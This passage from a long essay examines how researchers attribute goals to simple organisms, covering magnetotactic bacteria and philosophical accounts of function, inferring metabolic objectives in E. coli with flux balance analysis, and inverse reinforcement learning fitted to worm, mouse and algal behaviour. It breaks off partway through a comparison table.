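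Dretske's story also leaves out the cell's ability to sense oxygen. *M. gryphiswaldense* gathers where the water contains 2–4 micromolar oxygen, compared with 216 at the water's surface. It avoids water with either less or more oxygen, so the philosophers' usual description of a cell that seeks oxygen-free water does not fit this species. In a drop without oxygen, the cells swim towards one magnetic pole, but when air reaches them, they immediately turn round and swim towards the other. The compass aligns them with the magnetic field, and the oxygen level affects which way they swim along it.

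The cell therefore has a second source of information, which an ordinary thermostat lacks, and an observer can test what the cell does when the two conflict. Weigel and Pfeiffer put cells into thin glass capillaries that let in oxygen at one end, where the cells gather in a band at their preferred oxygen level. They used the band's brightness to estimate how many cells had reached it. After three hours, the band's peak brightness was 70–75% lower in cultures whose polarity did not match the field than in cultures whose polarity did. The few cells that reached the band in the mismatched cultures were probably the minority with the opposite polarity. The cells in this test usually followed the field rather than the oxygen gradient, but *The symbiotic magnetic-sensing hypothesis* reports that magnetotactic bacteria can follow an oxygen gradient even when the magnetic cue points the other way.

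Weigel and Pfeiffer also tested mutants that cannot build the crystals. The mutants formed bands about as dense as those of normal cells with the right polarity, and much denser than those of cells with the wrong one. So in the capillaries, the compass gave no obvious benefit, and it could do a lot of harm if its polarity was wrong. An earlier paper, *Influence of Magnetic Fields on Magneto-Aerotaxis*, had found a benefit. Cells settled at their preferred level within 90 minutes when a field ran along the oxygen gradient, but without a field they had not settled by the end of the experiment. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest that the compass may be more useful in conditions like those of natural sediment, where cells have less room to move. That is plausible, but it means that the benefit assumed in the textbook story is not easy to demonstrate.

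### Cells that swim the wrong way

In July 2004, researchers found bacteria in a Massachusetts pond that broke the textbook rule that magnetotactic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim north. Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards (2006), in *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, describe a chain of two to five round cells they named the barbell. They put drops of pond water near a magnet, in air, and watched which way the cells swam. More than 90% of the barbells swam south, which in Massachusetts means up, and so did nearly all of a population of small rods from the same pond.

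Each millilitre of water just below the level where the oxygen ran out contained about 46,000 barbells, although on the textbook account these cells should have been swimming to their deaths. North-seeking cells lived at the same depth, so the barbells were evidently not using their polarity to reach water with more oxygen. Simmons and colleagues saw such dense south-seeking populations only once. The effect was smaller the following summer, when south-seekers made up 12% of magnetotactic cells on average in the less oxygen-starved water, though this varied greatly between samples, and about 1% in the rest.

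The test may have been misleading. Cells in that layer of the pond rarely if ever meet as much oxygen as there is in a drop exposed to air, and they may behave differently in the pond. In Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), Simmons explained that researchers cannot observe the cells' behaviour directly in the environment. A simple reversal like that of *M. gryphiswaldense* would not help the barbells, however, because they would swim up when there was too much oxygen and down when there was too little, leaving their layer in either case. Simmons and colleagues suggest that north-seekers and south-seekers may have different sensors, which respond in opposite ways to concentrations they do not normally meet.

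Twenty years later, Weigel and Pfeiffer still list the coexistence of the two polarities as an open problem. One idea is that a few cells with the wrong polarity let a population recover quickly if the field reverses. Such cells would help their lineage but do worse themselves. But this idea could hardly explain a population in which nine out of ten cells swim the wrong way.

To apply Millikan's theory to the barbell, we would have to know how following the signal helped the cell's ancestors, and nobody does. The signal may have a definite meaning that no one can yet state. Neander's theory gives the same answer as before, because the barbell's crystals still respond to the field. The barbell also shows the risk of trying to help an organism by correcting its apparent mistakes. A helper who trusted the textbook would reverse the field over the pond to save barbells that were already doing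 well.

### What makes something a purpose

Millikan and Neander both rely on a selected-effects account of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes as the usual choice among such theories. On this account, a part's function is the effect for which it was selected. The compass is for reaching water with the right amount of oxygen if that is why cells with compasses outbred cells without them. The compass keeps this function even in a capillary where it makes no difference. This answer is more specific than "evolution's goal is reproduction", which Wentworth rejected as an account of what a cell wants. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* uses Dretske's bacteria to illustrate what happens when an organism meets conditions unlike those in which its traits evolved.

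Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich ground purpose in an organism's present organisation. A cell's parts depend on one another, and together they maintain the conditions that each needs to keep existing. The cell's goal is to maintain itself, and a part's function is its contribution to that goal. The compass therefore has a function in a pond where it helps keep the cell alive, even if the crystals first evolved for some other reason. It has no function in a capillary if it makes no difference there, whatever it did for the cell's ancestors.

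Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a rough test based on whether something placed at random in its normal surroundings can maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living bacterium passes, so it is a candidate for having goals. The chain of crystals it uses as a compass would fail on its own, so any goal belongs to the whole cell. A thermostat would also fail, although Bourrat and Barron discuss only biology. They consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, so the test does not tell us whether the cell is seeking low oxygen or a direction in the magnetic field.

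Daniel McShea's field theory takes the opposite approach and looks for the source of direction outside the thing it directs. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea count behaviour as goal-directed if it has two features:

- Persistence: the system returns to its path after something knocks it off course.
- Plasticity: the system finds that path from many different starting points.

They argue that these features come from a "field", a larger structure that surrounds and guides the system. For a dung beetle leaving a dung pile, the field is the polarised light of the sky. Beetles cannot find their way when shields block their view of the sky. In a similar test, *M. gryphiswaldense* mutants without a compass still reach the right layer. In a capillary, the guiding field is apparently the oxygen gradient, although a magnetic field can override it.

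Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom. They reserve agency for systems that also direct themselves from within. They contrast a swimmer carried out to sea by a current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. A magnetotactic cell seems to resemble both swimmers, because the field turns it passively while its own flagella drive it forward.

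The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises the range of meanings Okasha gives for "agent". The weakest definition covers anything whose action has an internal source, the strongest requires the action to express a prior mental intention, and those in between require some standard of success or failure. The magnetotactic cell meets the weakest definition because it powers its own swimming, and there is no reason to think it meets the strongest. Whether it meets one in between depends on where the standard comes from, and the other accounts disagree about that.

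Applied to the cell under the bar magnet, the accounts lead to different advice:

| Account | What happens at the surface | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | The compass fails to do what selection favoured it for | Take away the magnet |
| Self-maintaining organisation | The compass works against the cell's survival | Anything that keeps the cell alive, including removing oxygen from the surface water |
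| Field theory | The cell reaches the place to which the magnet's field guides it | The theory gives no advice |
| As-if agency | Success or failure, depending on the goal that the observer attributes | Depends on the same choice |

A helper who looked only at how the cell swims could not choose between these rows. In the accounts that do include advice, that advice is based on the cell's history or on what the cell needs to stay alive.

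### Does biology need the idea of agency?

Some biologists go further and treat agency as a real and neglected feature of all organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that this idea has no research programme. In their view there are two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, where past selection explains why an organism tends towards certain outcomes and physical mechanisms explain how it reaches them. The other involves mental representations of goals, which perhaps very few species have. They argue that yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing further that agency is needed to explain.

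They also argue that without selection, nobody can say what an organism's goal is. If a stem cell dies without specialising, for example, we could not tell whether its goal was to specialise or to die. Persistence and plasticity do not settle this, because all animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many interruptions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use field theory to decide what to help with. Babcock and McShea can reply that they already count falling rocks as goal-directed, but then having a goal is too common to be a reason for helping.

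Organisms sometimes pursue outcomes that harm them. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the surface for water. DiFrisco and Gawne deny that such cases show that the organism has goals of its own. Past selection explains why the insect responds to that cue, and a change in its surroundings explains why the response now fails. They would presumably treat the bar magnet the same way.

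Another objection is that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole causes what its parts do, because testing a cause requires changing it, and nobody can change a whole cell without changing its parts. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing also does not predict when healing will fail. DiFrisco and Gawne challenge defenders of agency to show what the concept can do for research that existing explanations cannot do better.

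In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanism or selection. He sees agency as something to explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and melting is no less real because we can describe it in terms of water molecules. Evolution gives organisms their goals, but knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares does not tell us when a particular fox will give up. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how organisms in general set priorities and settle conflicts between goals.

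Ball is right that a history of selection does not explain how a behaviour works. But DiFrisco and Gawne do not rely on selection alone, and a full account of the fox's brain and circumstances would explain its behaviour without a theory of agency. Ball's argument from error correction is better. Biologists routinely say that cells correct errors in copying DNA, and an error requires some standard of correctness. However, DiFrisco and Gawne could take that standard from selection. The remaining question is whether classing both foxes and bacteria as agents leads to any discoveries. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, likewise requires any scientific account of agency to show that explanations cannot do without it.

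The argument continued in 2026. In February, Levin and Resnik (2026) proposed in *Mind Everywhere* that descriptions of goals be judged by whether they can be tested and whether they lead to the discovery of new capabilities. That is a fair standard, but the sorting experiments that Levin helped to run did not meet it, because the researchers spoke of preferences only afterwards. In May, Bourrat and Barron took a middle position, treating goals as a useful shorthand and a good source of hypotheses but warning that the shorthand can mislead. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

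In July 2026, Ball's essay *Is Life Just Different?* in Quanta Magazine presented both sides. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whom DiFrisco and Gawne had criticised, replied that they had misunderstood her. She said that agency in her sense involves no desire or intention and can be tested empirically. Okasha remarked that agency often seems to be just "a fancy synonym" for the flexibility that biologists have always known organisms to have. Ball, who defends the idea of agency, remained cautiously optimistic but acknowledged that no proper theory of it yet existed, so even by his account nobody had met DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge.

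Attributing goals to magnetotactic bacteria predicts their behaviour correctly in one case and wrongly in another. Someone who assumed that *M. gryphiswaldense* seeks a certain level of oxygen would have correctly expected it to turn round in a drop without oxygen, while someone who knew only which way it swims in air would not. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this, since they allow that talk of agency gives some very basic predictions when nobody knows how a system works, and the mechanism behind the cell's polarity is still largely unknown. But a pond in Massachusetts was full of bacteria that swim south, which the same assumption about oxygen implied should not happen.

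## Objective functions inferred from E. coli metabolism

Besides steering, an *E. coli* cell has to divide its food among hundreds of chemical reactions. It turns some of the sugar into new cell material, burns some for energy, and releases some as waste. Biologists know this network of reactions much better than they know how the cell controls it. To predict how fast each reaction runs, they often assume that the cell maximises something, usually growth, and calculate the rates that follow. Since 2003 several groups have worked backwards from measured rates to the objective, as Kalman did for controllers.

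### Flux balance analysis

The standard forward calculation is called flux balance analysis, and *FBApro* (2026) gives a compact statement of it. A flux is the rate of one reaction, and the vector v lists all the fluxes in the cell. The matrix S records how much of each chemical each reaction makes or uses, so Sv gives the rate at which the amount of each chemical changes. The method assumes a steady state, in which no chemical builds up or runs out, and then solves

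maximise cᵀv, subject to Sv = 0 and lower limit ≤ v ≤ upper limit.

The vector c gives each reaction a weight in the objective. Usually only the biomass reaction has any weight. This artificial reaction combines amino acids, fats and other building blocks in the proportions that chemists have measured in real cells. Without a cap on food uptake, growth in the model would have no limit. The model doesn't need data on how fast individual enzymes work, which biologists mostly lack. Without those data, many sets of reaction rates satisfy the other conditions, so the model uses the objective to select among them.

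An invented cell with four reactions shows how much the choice of objective matters:

1. Uptake brings in sugar, at a rate of at most 10.
2. Burning turns one unit of sugar into four units of energy.
3. Growth uses one unit of sugar and six units of energy.
4. Other work uses energy and nothing else.

None of these can run backwards. A steady state requires v₁ = v₂ + v₃ for sugar and 4v₂ = 6v₃ + v₄ for energy.

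| Objective | Uptake | Burning | Growth | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most growth | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Most other work | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most burning | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most uptake | 10 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 40 |

Maximising growth and maximising other work lead to different predictions, but maximising other work and maximising burning lead to the same one. Maximising uptake determines only the first rate. Because the cap fixes uptake at 10, maximising growth here is the same as maximising growth per unit of sugar.

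### From measured rates back to objectives

Suppose an observer measures the rates in the first row. At full uptake, each extra unit of growth costs one unit of burning and ten units of other work, four that the burnt sugar would have supplied and six that growth consumes. If no weight is negative, the measured rates are therefore optimal whenever

c₃ ≥ c₂ + 10c₄.

This condition holds for a cell whose objective is growth alone, one whose objective is uptake alone, and one whose objective gives growth a weight of 11 and other work a weight of 1. If the weight on growth in the last objective were 9 instead, the model would predict no growth.

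Burgard and Maranas (2003), in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions*, searched for weights on reactions that would make measured *E. coli* fluxes optimal. They applied their method, ObjFind, to cells grown with and without oxygen. According to a review by Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025), *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, the weights were similar in the two conditions although the fluxes differed, as one would hope if the weights described a goal. But ObjFind can settle on a local optimum, and it doesn't identify the other weights that would fit. Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, let the objective be a new reaction instead of a weighting of existing ones, which widens the search but has the same weakness.

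Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, developed a method to compute the whole set of linear objectives that fit the data. They first tested it on simulated *E. coli* that maximised growth on glucose, succinate or glycerol. The method recovered growth every time, along with alternatives. On succinate, for example, maximising succinate uptake fitted equally well, because a cell short of one nutrient has to take in as much of it as it can to maximise growth. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity "a fundamental theoretical limit" of linear models, which better algorithms won't remove.

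Real measurements contain errors, and even small ones can make the objective hard to infer. If the observer of the four-reaction cell measures 10, 7, 3 and 10, growth is below its maximum, so a pure growth objective no longer fits exactly. A pure uptake objective still fits, but it predicts almost nothing about the other rates. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the fluxes stopped being informative about the growth objective once noise reached somewhere between 1% and 10% of their overall size.

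The same team then analysed real *E. coli* from Richard Lenski's laboratory, where populations had evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations. Infinitely many objectives fitted each strain, but growth alone fitted neither the ancestor nor any evolved strain. Strains that released little acetate, a waste product, had a different range of possible objectives from those that released a lot. This adds little to the acetate measurements, which already showed the difference. Zhao and colleagues also suggest a mechanical explanation, in which all the populations evolved faster sugar uptake but only some evolved the enzymes to keep up with it.

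Their work on another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, raises the same doubt. When the cells released pyruvate, the method allowed a large weight on releasing it, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the release may be unwanted overflow. If so, an observer who treated the weight as a goal would mistake a limitation of the cell for one of its aims, much as an observer who assumes the wrong planner misreads a person's slips.

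### Eleven objectives and six ways of growing

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested 11 candidate objectives against data, using a model with 98 reactions. Some objectives maximised a yield, such as biomass or energy (ATP) per unit of glucose. Others minimised the glucose used, the number of active reactions or the total flux. A few combined the two approaches, for example by maximising ATP relative to the sum of squared fluxes. The team ran each objective on its own and with each of eight sets of extra constraints, which made 99 combinations.

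The data came from cells fed glucose containing carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. Different pathways rearrange the carbon atoms differently, so the pattern of heavy atoms in the cell's products shows which pathways the sugar took. Ten ratios at branch points were enough to describe all the fluxes in the model. One important branch point is acetyl-CoA, a breakdown product of sugar. The cell can send it into the citric acid cycle, which yields a lot of energy when oxygen is available, or turn it into acetate and discard it.

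| Growth conditions | Into the citric acid cycle | Released as acetate | Best objectives without extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, oxygen | 24% | 58% | ATP per unit of flux |
| Plenty of glucose, nitrate instead of oxygen | 2% | 65% | ATP per unit of flux |
| Plenty of glucose, neither | 2% | 34% | All main candidates similar |
| Scarce glucose, slow growth | 64% | 0% | ATP yield or biomass yield |
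| Scarce glucose, faster growth | 85% | 0% | ATP yield or biomass yield |
| Scarce ammonium | 50% | 4% | ATP yield or biomass yield |

No objective fitted every row. Cells with plenty of glucose and oxygen threw away more than half of their acetyl-CoA, which a cell maximising ATP per glucose molecule would not do. Maximising ATP per unit of flux predicts this waste, because it favours short pathways that need less enzyme. But for cells short of food, Schuetz and colleagues found this objective "basically useless" without further constraints. In the third row, the objectives did about equally well because the network had few options left and some measurements were imprecise, so that row is hardly evidence for any of them.

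The comparison was also uneven because the model received the measured growth rate as an input for every objective except the two that maximised biomass. With the ATP objectives, the model therefore predicted a cell's metabolism at a known growth rate, but not the growth rate itself.

A limit on oxygen uptake can explain the acetate without a change of goal. When Schuetz and colleagues capped oxygen uptake, maximising plain ATP yield also predicted acetate release, since the model cell could no longer burn everything. The cap had to be no higher than about 15 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, which is at the top of the measured range. Maximising biomass yield could also predict acetate release, but under one standard assumption about respiration it needed a cap of 5 to 7, which is unrealistically low. Different combinations of goal and limit can therefore explain the same behaviour,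 and an observer has to measure the limit separately to rule out some of these combinations.

*A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli’s decision between fermentation and respiration* (2019) goes further and derives both patterns from a single goal, the fastest possible growth. Making enzymes is costly, and so is taking in sugar. The fastest-growing cell is the one with the lowest total cost per unit of growth,

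enzyme cost + w × sugar needed,

where w is the cost of acquiring a unit of sugar. In an invented example, respiration needs 3 units of enzyme and 1 of sugar, and fermentation needs 1 of enzyme and 3 of sugar. The totals are 3 + w and 1 + 3w, so the cell should ferment when w is below 1 and respire when it is above. An observer who ignored enzyme costs would think that the cell's goal had changed when food became scarce. This seems a better account than a list of goals for different conditions, because it also says when the behaviour should switch.

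### A compromise between three objectives

In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) instead let the cell have several objectives at once. They compared 54 objectives with 44 sets of measured *E. coli* fluxes. Five of the objectives fitted under some conditions. No pair of those five could account for all the data, but maximizing ATP, maximizing biomass and minimizing total flux together could.

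These objectives conflict, so the team computed a Pareto surface, the set of points where the cell cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. On axes running from 0 to 1, all 44 measurements lay within 0.025 of the surface, much closer than most of 10,000 randomly generated sets of fluxes. Eight other species of bacteria, including *Bacillus subtilis*, also lay close to their own surfaces, but *B. subtilis* mutants with strongly altered fluxes lay further away.

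The comparison with random fluxes shows that this result is not trivial. It is still a weaker claim than it may appear, because the researchers chose the three objectives after seeing which ones fitted and because a surface permits many different compromises among them. Cells with plenty of glucose clustered in one region of the surface, while cells with little glucose were spread across another. The three objectives don't explain either group's position.

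The measured cells also sat slightly below the surface. At that distance, one flux could have been anywhere from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram per hour without making the cells any less optimal, yet it was nearly the same in all the strains. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues propose that cells give up a little efficiency so that they need fewer adjustments when conditions change. Adding an objective can make almost any shortfall look rational, but this one led to a prediction.

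The team tested the hypothesis on *E. coli* that had evolved for 1,000 generations with glucose and acetate alternating. The population had split into two types, one quick to switch foods and one slow. As predicted, the quick type needed smaller changes in its fluxes to go from glucose to acetate. The slow type, for which the hypothesis made no prediction, grew faster on glucose but needed larger changes than its ancestor. Both types came from the same ancestor and lived in the same flask, so the conditions there did not determine which compromise a cell would make.

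### Forty days on glycerol

In *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) compared the cells' growth with the maximum a model predicted from how much food and oxygen they took up. The cells grew about as well as predicted on malate, succinate, acetate and glucose, but much worse on glycerol, where the growth objective at first failed. The researchers then kept cultures growing on glycerol at 30 °C, moving some of the cells to fresh medium before the old food ran out.

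Over 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which shortened the doubling time from three hours to about an hour and a quarter. Growth now matched the model's optimum, without any adjustment to the model. A second culture took a slightly different path to nearly the same endpoint. Both cultures' growth rates stayed the same over another 300 generations.

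The optimum is a relation between growth rate and food uptake, not a maximum growth rate. Cells on the other four foods began near the optimum and still evolved to grow 17% to 21% faster, mostly by taking up food faster. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* (2011) reports later glycerol strains that reached growth rates of 0.64 per hour, or 0.74 if they evolved with a chemical that causes mutations. The model correctly predicted how efficiently evolved cells would use glycerol, but the plateau was not the fastest growth that evolution could achieve.

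On the first day, the cells did not maximise growth on glycerol. Nothing they did suggests that they wanted to grow but were bad at using glycerol, rather than simply that their controls had been shaped on other foods. The procedure for transferring cells favoured growth throughout the experiment, because faster growers left more descendants in each new flask. Feist and Palsson (2016), in *What do cells actually want?*, accept much of this. They say that an objective function represents changes over many generations as fitness improves, and they call the objectives in such experiments "man-made" because the experimenter imposes the selection. The growth objective in this experiment therefore belongs to selection, and the evolved cells had acquired chemistry that served it on glycerol. Wentworth made the same distinction between evolution's goal and that of the cell it produces.

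The objective has limits even as a description of selection. Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013), in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, compared predicted and measured fluxes in three evolution experiments and found that the predictions were better for strains that had started further from the optimum. Some strains moved away from the predicted efficiency as they evolved. One likely reason is that the calculation maximizes growth per unit of food, while competition in a flask can favor cells that consume food quickly, even if they waste some of it.

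### What biologists count as success

Biologists usually accept an objective if it predicts results they did not use to choose it, such as which gene deletions will kill a cell, what evolved strains will look like, or how fluxes will change in a mutant. The field is doing well by that standard. *Accurate prediction of flux distributions compatible with metabolite concentration effects* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured fluxes across 17 mutant strains of *E. coli*. Correlations can overstate a model's accuracy, because the main route for breaking down sugar carries far more flux than the side routes in almost any strain. That is one reason to compare ratios at branch points, as Schuetz and colleagues did.

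The accuracy of a model's predictions may depend little on its objective. Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi (2026), in *CellTarget*, inferred objectives for hamster cells, which drug companies use to produce antibodies. They gave the program from about six candidate reactions to every reaction in the model. Adding candidates did not improve the fit and mainly spread the weight over more reactions. With one small set of candidates, the objective inferred for a model of 144 reactions had most of its weight on growth, antibody production and the uptake of glutamine, a nutrient. In a much larger model of the same cells, only glutamine had a large weight. Both models reproduced the measured fluxes well.

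Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the constraints mattered more than the objective. They are right, but this is partly a result of their method. They set the flux limits from the measurements, so the model already contained much of what it was supposed to predict. They also caution against mistaking an objective function for an organism's literal goal.

Other recent work has mostly made the inferred objectives more flexible. *Optimization-based framework with flux balance analysis (FBA) and metabolic pathway analysis (MPA)* (Wen, Papoutsakis and Ierapetritou, 2025) lets the weights differ between stages of a biological process. Lin and colleagues describe a method that infers separate objectives for individual cells and can distinguish dividing cells from resting ones. Such objectives are useful for describing what a cell is doing, but if the weights may change whenever the behaviour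 does, we can't use them to predict what the cell will do next unless something else predicts the weights. Lin and colleagues find no consensus on which method is best.

Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing several conditions and keeping the objectives that fit them all. This would help with the four-reaction cell, where an experimenter could, for example, block the growth reaction and see whether sugar uptake continues. If uptake stopped, that would count against it as the goal. If uptake continued, the goal might be uptake, or it might be growth, with the cell unable to detect that growth had stopped. A helper who assumed the goal was uptake would keep feeding a cell that could only burn the sugar.

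## Reward functions fitted to the paths of an alga and a worm

For years, researchers mainly applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to people and machines. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues applied it, to their knowledge for the first time, to a freely moving animal, the millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A worm that has been well fed at a constant temperature later heads for that temperature, while a worm that has been starved there avoids it.

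### A worm on a temperature gradient

The researchers kept worms at 20 °C, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time in the middle of a plate of agar gel without food. The temperature rose steadily across the plate, from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C or 20 to 26 °C. Software tracked individual worms for 60 minutes.

Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing. They left out the worm's position because a worm cannot sense where it is on the plate. In their model, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ is proportional to

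P(s′|s) × exp(v(s′)).

P(s′|s) is the passive probability of the move, meaning how likely it would be if the worm kept going in roughly the same direction. The value v(s′) is the total reward the worm can expect from s′ onwards, minus the cost of control, which grows as the worm's moves depart from the passive ones.

In an invented example, a worm at 20 °C would passively end up slightly colder, at the same temperature or slightly warmer with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If staying at 20 has a value ln 2 higher than the other two, its probability counts double, and the three become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An observer works backwards by dividing the observed probabilities by the passive ones. The reward then follows from

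r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ P(s′|s) exp(v(s′)), summed over every next state s′.

With known passive probabilities and enough data, only one reward fits this model, because a single number for each destination has to account for moves from every starting point. For the noisy agents that Cao and colleagues studied, an observer could choose any value for each state and still find a reward that fitted. The uniqueness here comes from the model's assumptions about passive movement and the penalty for control.

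The worms visited some states rarely, so the researchers also assumed that similar states have similar values, and penalised differences in value between neighbouring states. They tested this on simulated worms that followed a value function they had designed, and the penalty cut the error on new simulated data by 88.1%. This is good evidence that the method works on worms that obey the model, but it does not show that real worms obey it.

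### What the fitted values look like

| Worms | Behaviour on the plate | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gather near 20 °C | Highest at a steady 20 °C; warming is good below 20 and cooling is good above it |
| Starved | Spread out in the cooler region | Lower at 20 °C than around it, with no preference for warming or cooling |
| Fed, without AFD neurons | Head for the cold | Rise as the temperature falls, with no preference for warming or cooling |
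| Fed, without AWC or ASI neurons | Like normal fed worms | Like normal fed worms |

Fed and starved worms also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. The result for AFD neurons fits earlier recordings, which showed that these neurons respond to the rate of temperature change.

To check the values for fed worms, the researchers divided the data into nine parts, fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth. They compared two reward functions, and the one based on temperature and its rate of change predicted the worms' next states better than the one based on temperature alone (p = 0.0002). They also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times and found that worms that ignored temperature would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern of values (p < 0.001). A worm with a simple reflex to warming would probably pass both tests, because neither compares a goal with a mechanical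 rule. Orseau and colleagues did make that comparison for the triangle in their grid.

The experimenters' choice of passive movement matters even more than their choice of state. In the example above, suppose an observer takes the passive probabilities to be 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, because the worm's nervous system happens to make it linger at 20 °C. Dividing the observed probabilities by these gives 1 each time, so every state has the same value and the worm has no goal. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that one can choose the passive distribution freely. They used bell curves and chose the widths that best predicted the worms' behavior. Recording how worms turn on a plate of uniform temperature would give the passive movements some independent support.

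The model also misses part of the behaviour. Worms alternate between long, gently curving runs and brief sharp turns. Most of the data came from runs, and the researchers found no relationship between the fitted values and the rate of sharp turns. This is a serious gap, because worms also navigate by making sharp turns more often in some directions than in others.

Yamaguchi and colleagues write that they identified which states are pleasant and unpleasant for the worm, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The fitted values concern only what the worm senses, and they peak at 20 °C on a plate without food. A helper who believed the claim and maximised these values would keep the worm at 20 °C until it starved.

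### A circuit that steers without a reward

Muneki Ikeda, who had worked on the reward study, later helped build a mechanical explanation of the same kind of migration. In *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021) simulated a small circuit from the AFD neuron to the motor neurons in the worm's neck. The circuit had 23 unknown numbers, such as the strengths of its connections. They used a program that mimics evolution to search for numbers that would make simulated worms migrate and steer like real ones. In 200 runs, it produced eight circuits that fitted well.

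The researchers tested the circuits between 14 and 20 °C. In all eight, a rise in temperature lasting several seconds straightened the worm's path between 18 and 20 °C, and a fall bent it between 16 and 20 °C. The researchers then replaced the circuit with this rule alone and had the simulation choose at random whether each bend went left or right. The worms still reached the warm side. So a worm can find warmth without knowing which direction is warmer, much as *E. coli* finds better conditions by tumbling later when conditions improve.

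The eight circuits had no obvious pattern of connection strengths in common, so the data fit more than one mechanism, just as behavior usually fits more than one goal. But biologists could in principle measure the connections, unlike a goal. The circuits also reproduced the steering defects of worms that lacked particular cells, although the search had not used data on those defects.

A goal description has some advantages here, because the fitted values cover worms on both sides of 20 °C and their movement along lines of constant temperature. Ikeda and colleagues, by contrast, evolved separate circuits for climbing and descending the temperature gradient, left constant-temperature movement for later and copied the sharp turns from recordings. But a reflex such as "bend less when the temperature is moving towards 20 °C" could also cover both sides. It uses the same two measurements as the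 fitted values and makes similar predictions.

Ikeda and colleagues suggest changing the temperature over time while watching how worms steer. They want to learn which temperature signals matter, but a version of this experiment could also help distinguish a goal from a reflex. Suppose the whole plate slowly warms from 18 °C, wherever the worm goes. The reflex would straighten the worm's path. A worm that chose its moves for their effect on temperature would have no reason to straighten its path, unless it wrongly believed that its own movement was causing the warming. Repeating the experiment would show whether experience corrects that belief.

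### Looking for the reward inside a mouse

A fitted reward would be more convincing if it matched something measurable inside the animal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward, then compared those rewards with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signalling reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because dopamine often seems to signal that a reward was better than expected, not the reward itself.

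*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tested its method on simulated agents with known rewards before applying it to mice in a maze. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* proposes using IRL on cancer cells. It cites the worm study and a study by Ashwood and colleagues. They found different rewards for mice with restricted and unrestricted access to water, and these rewards changed over time. The effect of thirst is reassuring, but it also shows that a reward inferred from an animal in one condition may not apply in another.

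### An alga that runs or tumbles

*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled green alga that swims with two flagella and has no neurons to record from. Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux (2026), in *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks*, fitted a reward to 30 recorded tracks of these cells near a light. Their model works as follows:

1. The light lies at one of five angles to the cell's heading. The cell cannot observe this angle directly.
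2. The cell has a left and a right light sensor, each of which is either on or off, so there are four possible readings. A real cell has only one light sensor and spins as it swims, and the two sensors are a simplification.
3. The cell uses the current reading to work out how probable each angle is. It has no memory of earlier readings.
4. It either runs, which keeps its heading, or tumbles, which gives it a random new one.

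The value of an action a is

V(a) = (expected reward) + λ × (expected information).

The information term measures how much the next reading would reveal about the angle, and λ is the weight on curiosity. The cell chooses a with probability proportional to exp(V(a)/τ), where a higher τ makes its choices more random. Tang and colleagues also designed chemical reactions that could approximate these calculations. This shows that a cell could work this way, but not that it does.

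They fitted the reward to 26 tracks and kept four for testing. As expected, the fitted reward was highest when the cell faced the light. They compared the model with two mechanical rules under which a cell tumbles more often the further it points away from the light. Under one rule the cell turns on the spot, and under the other it drifts as it turns.

| | Share of time steps with a tumble | Distance from real cells' headings |
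|---|---|---|
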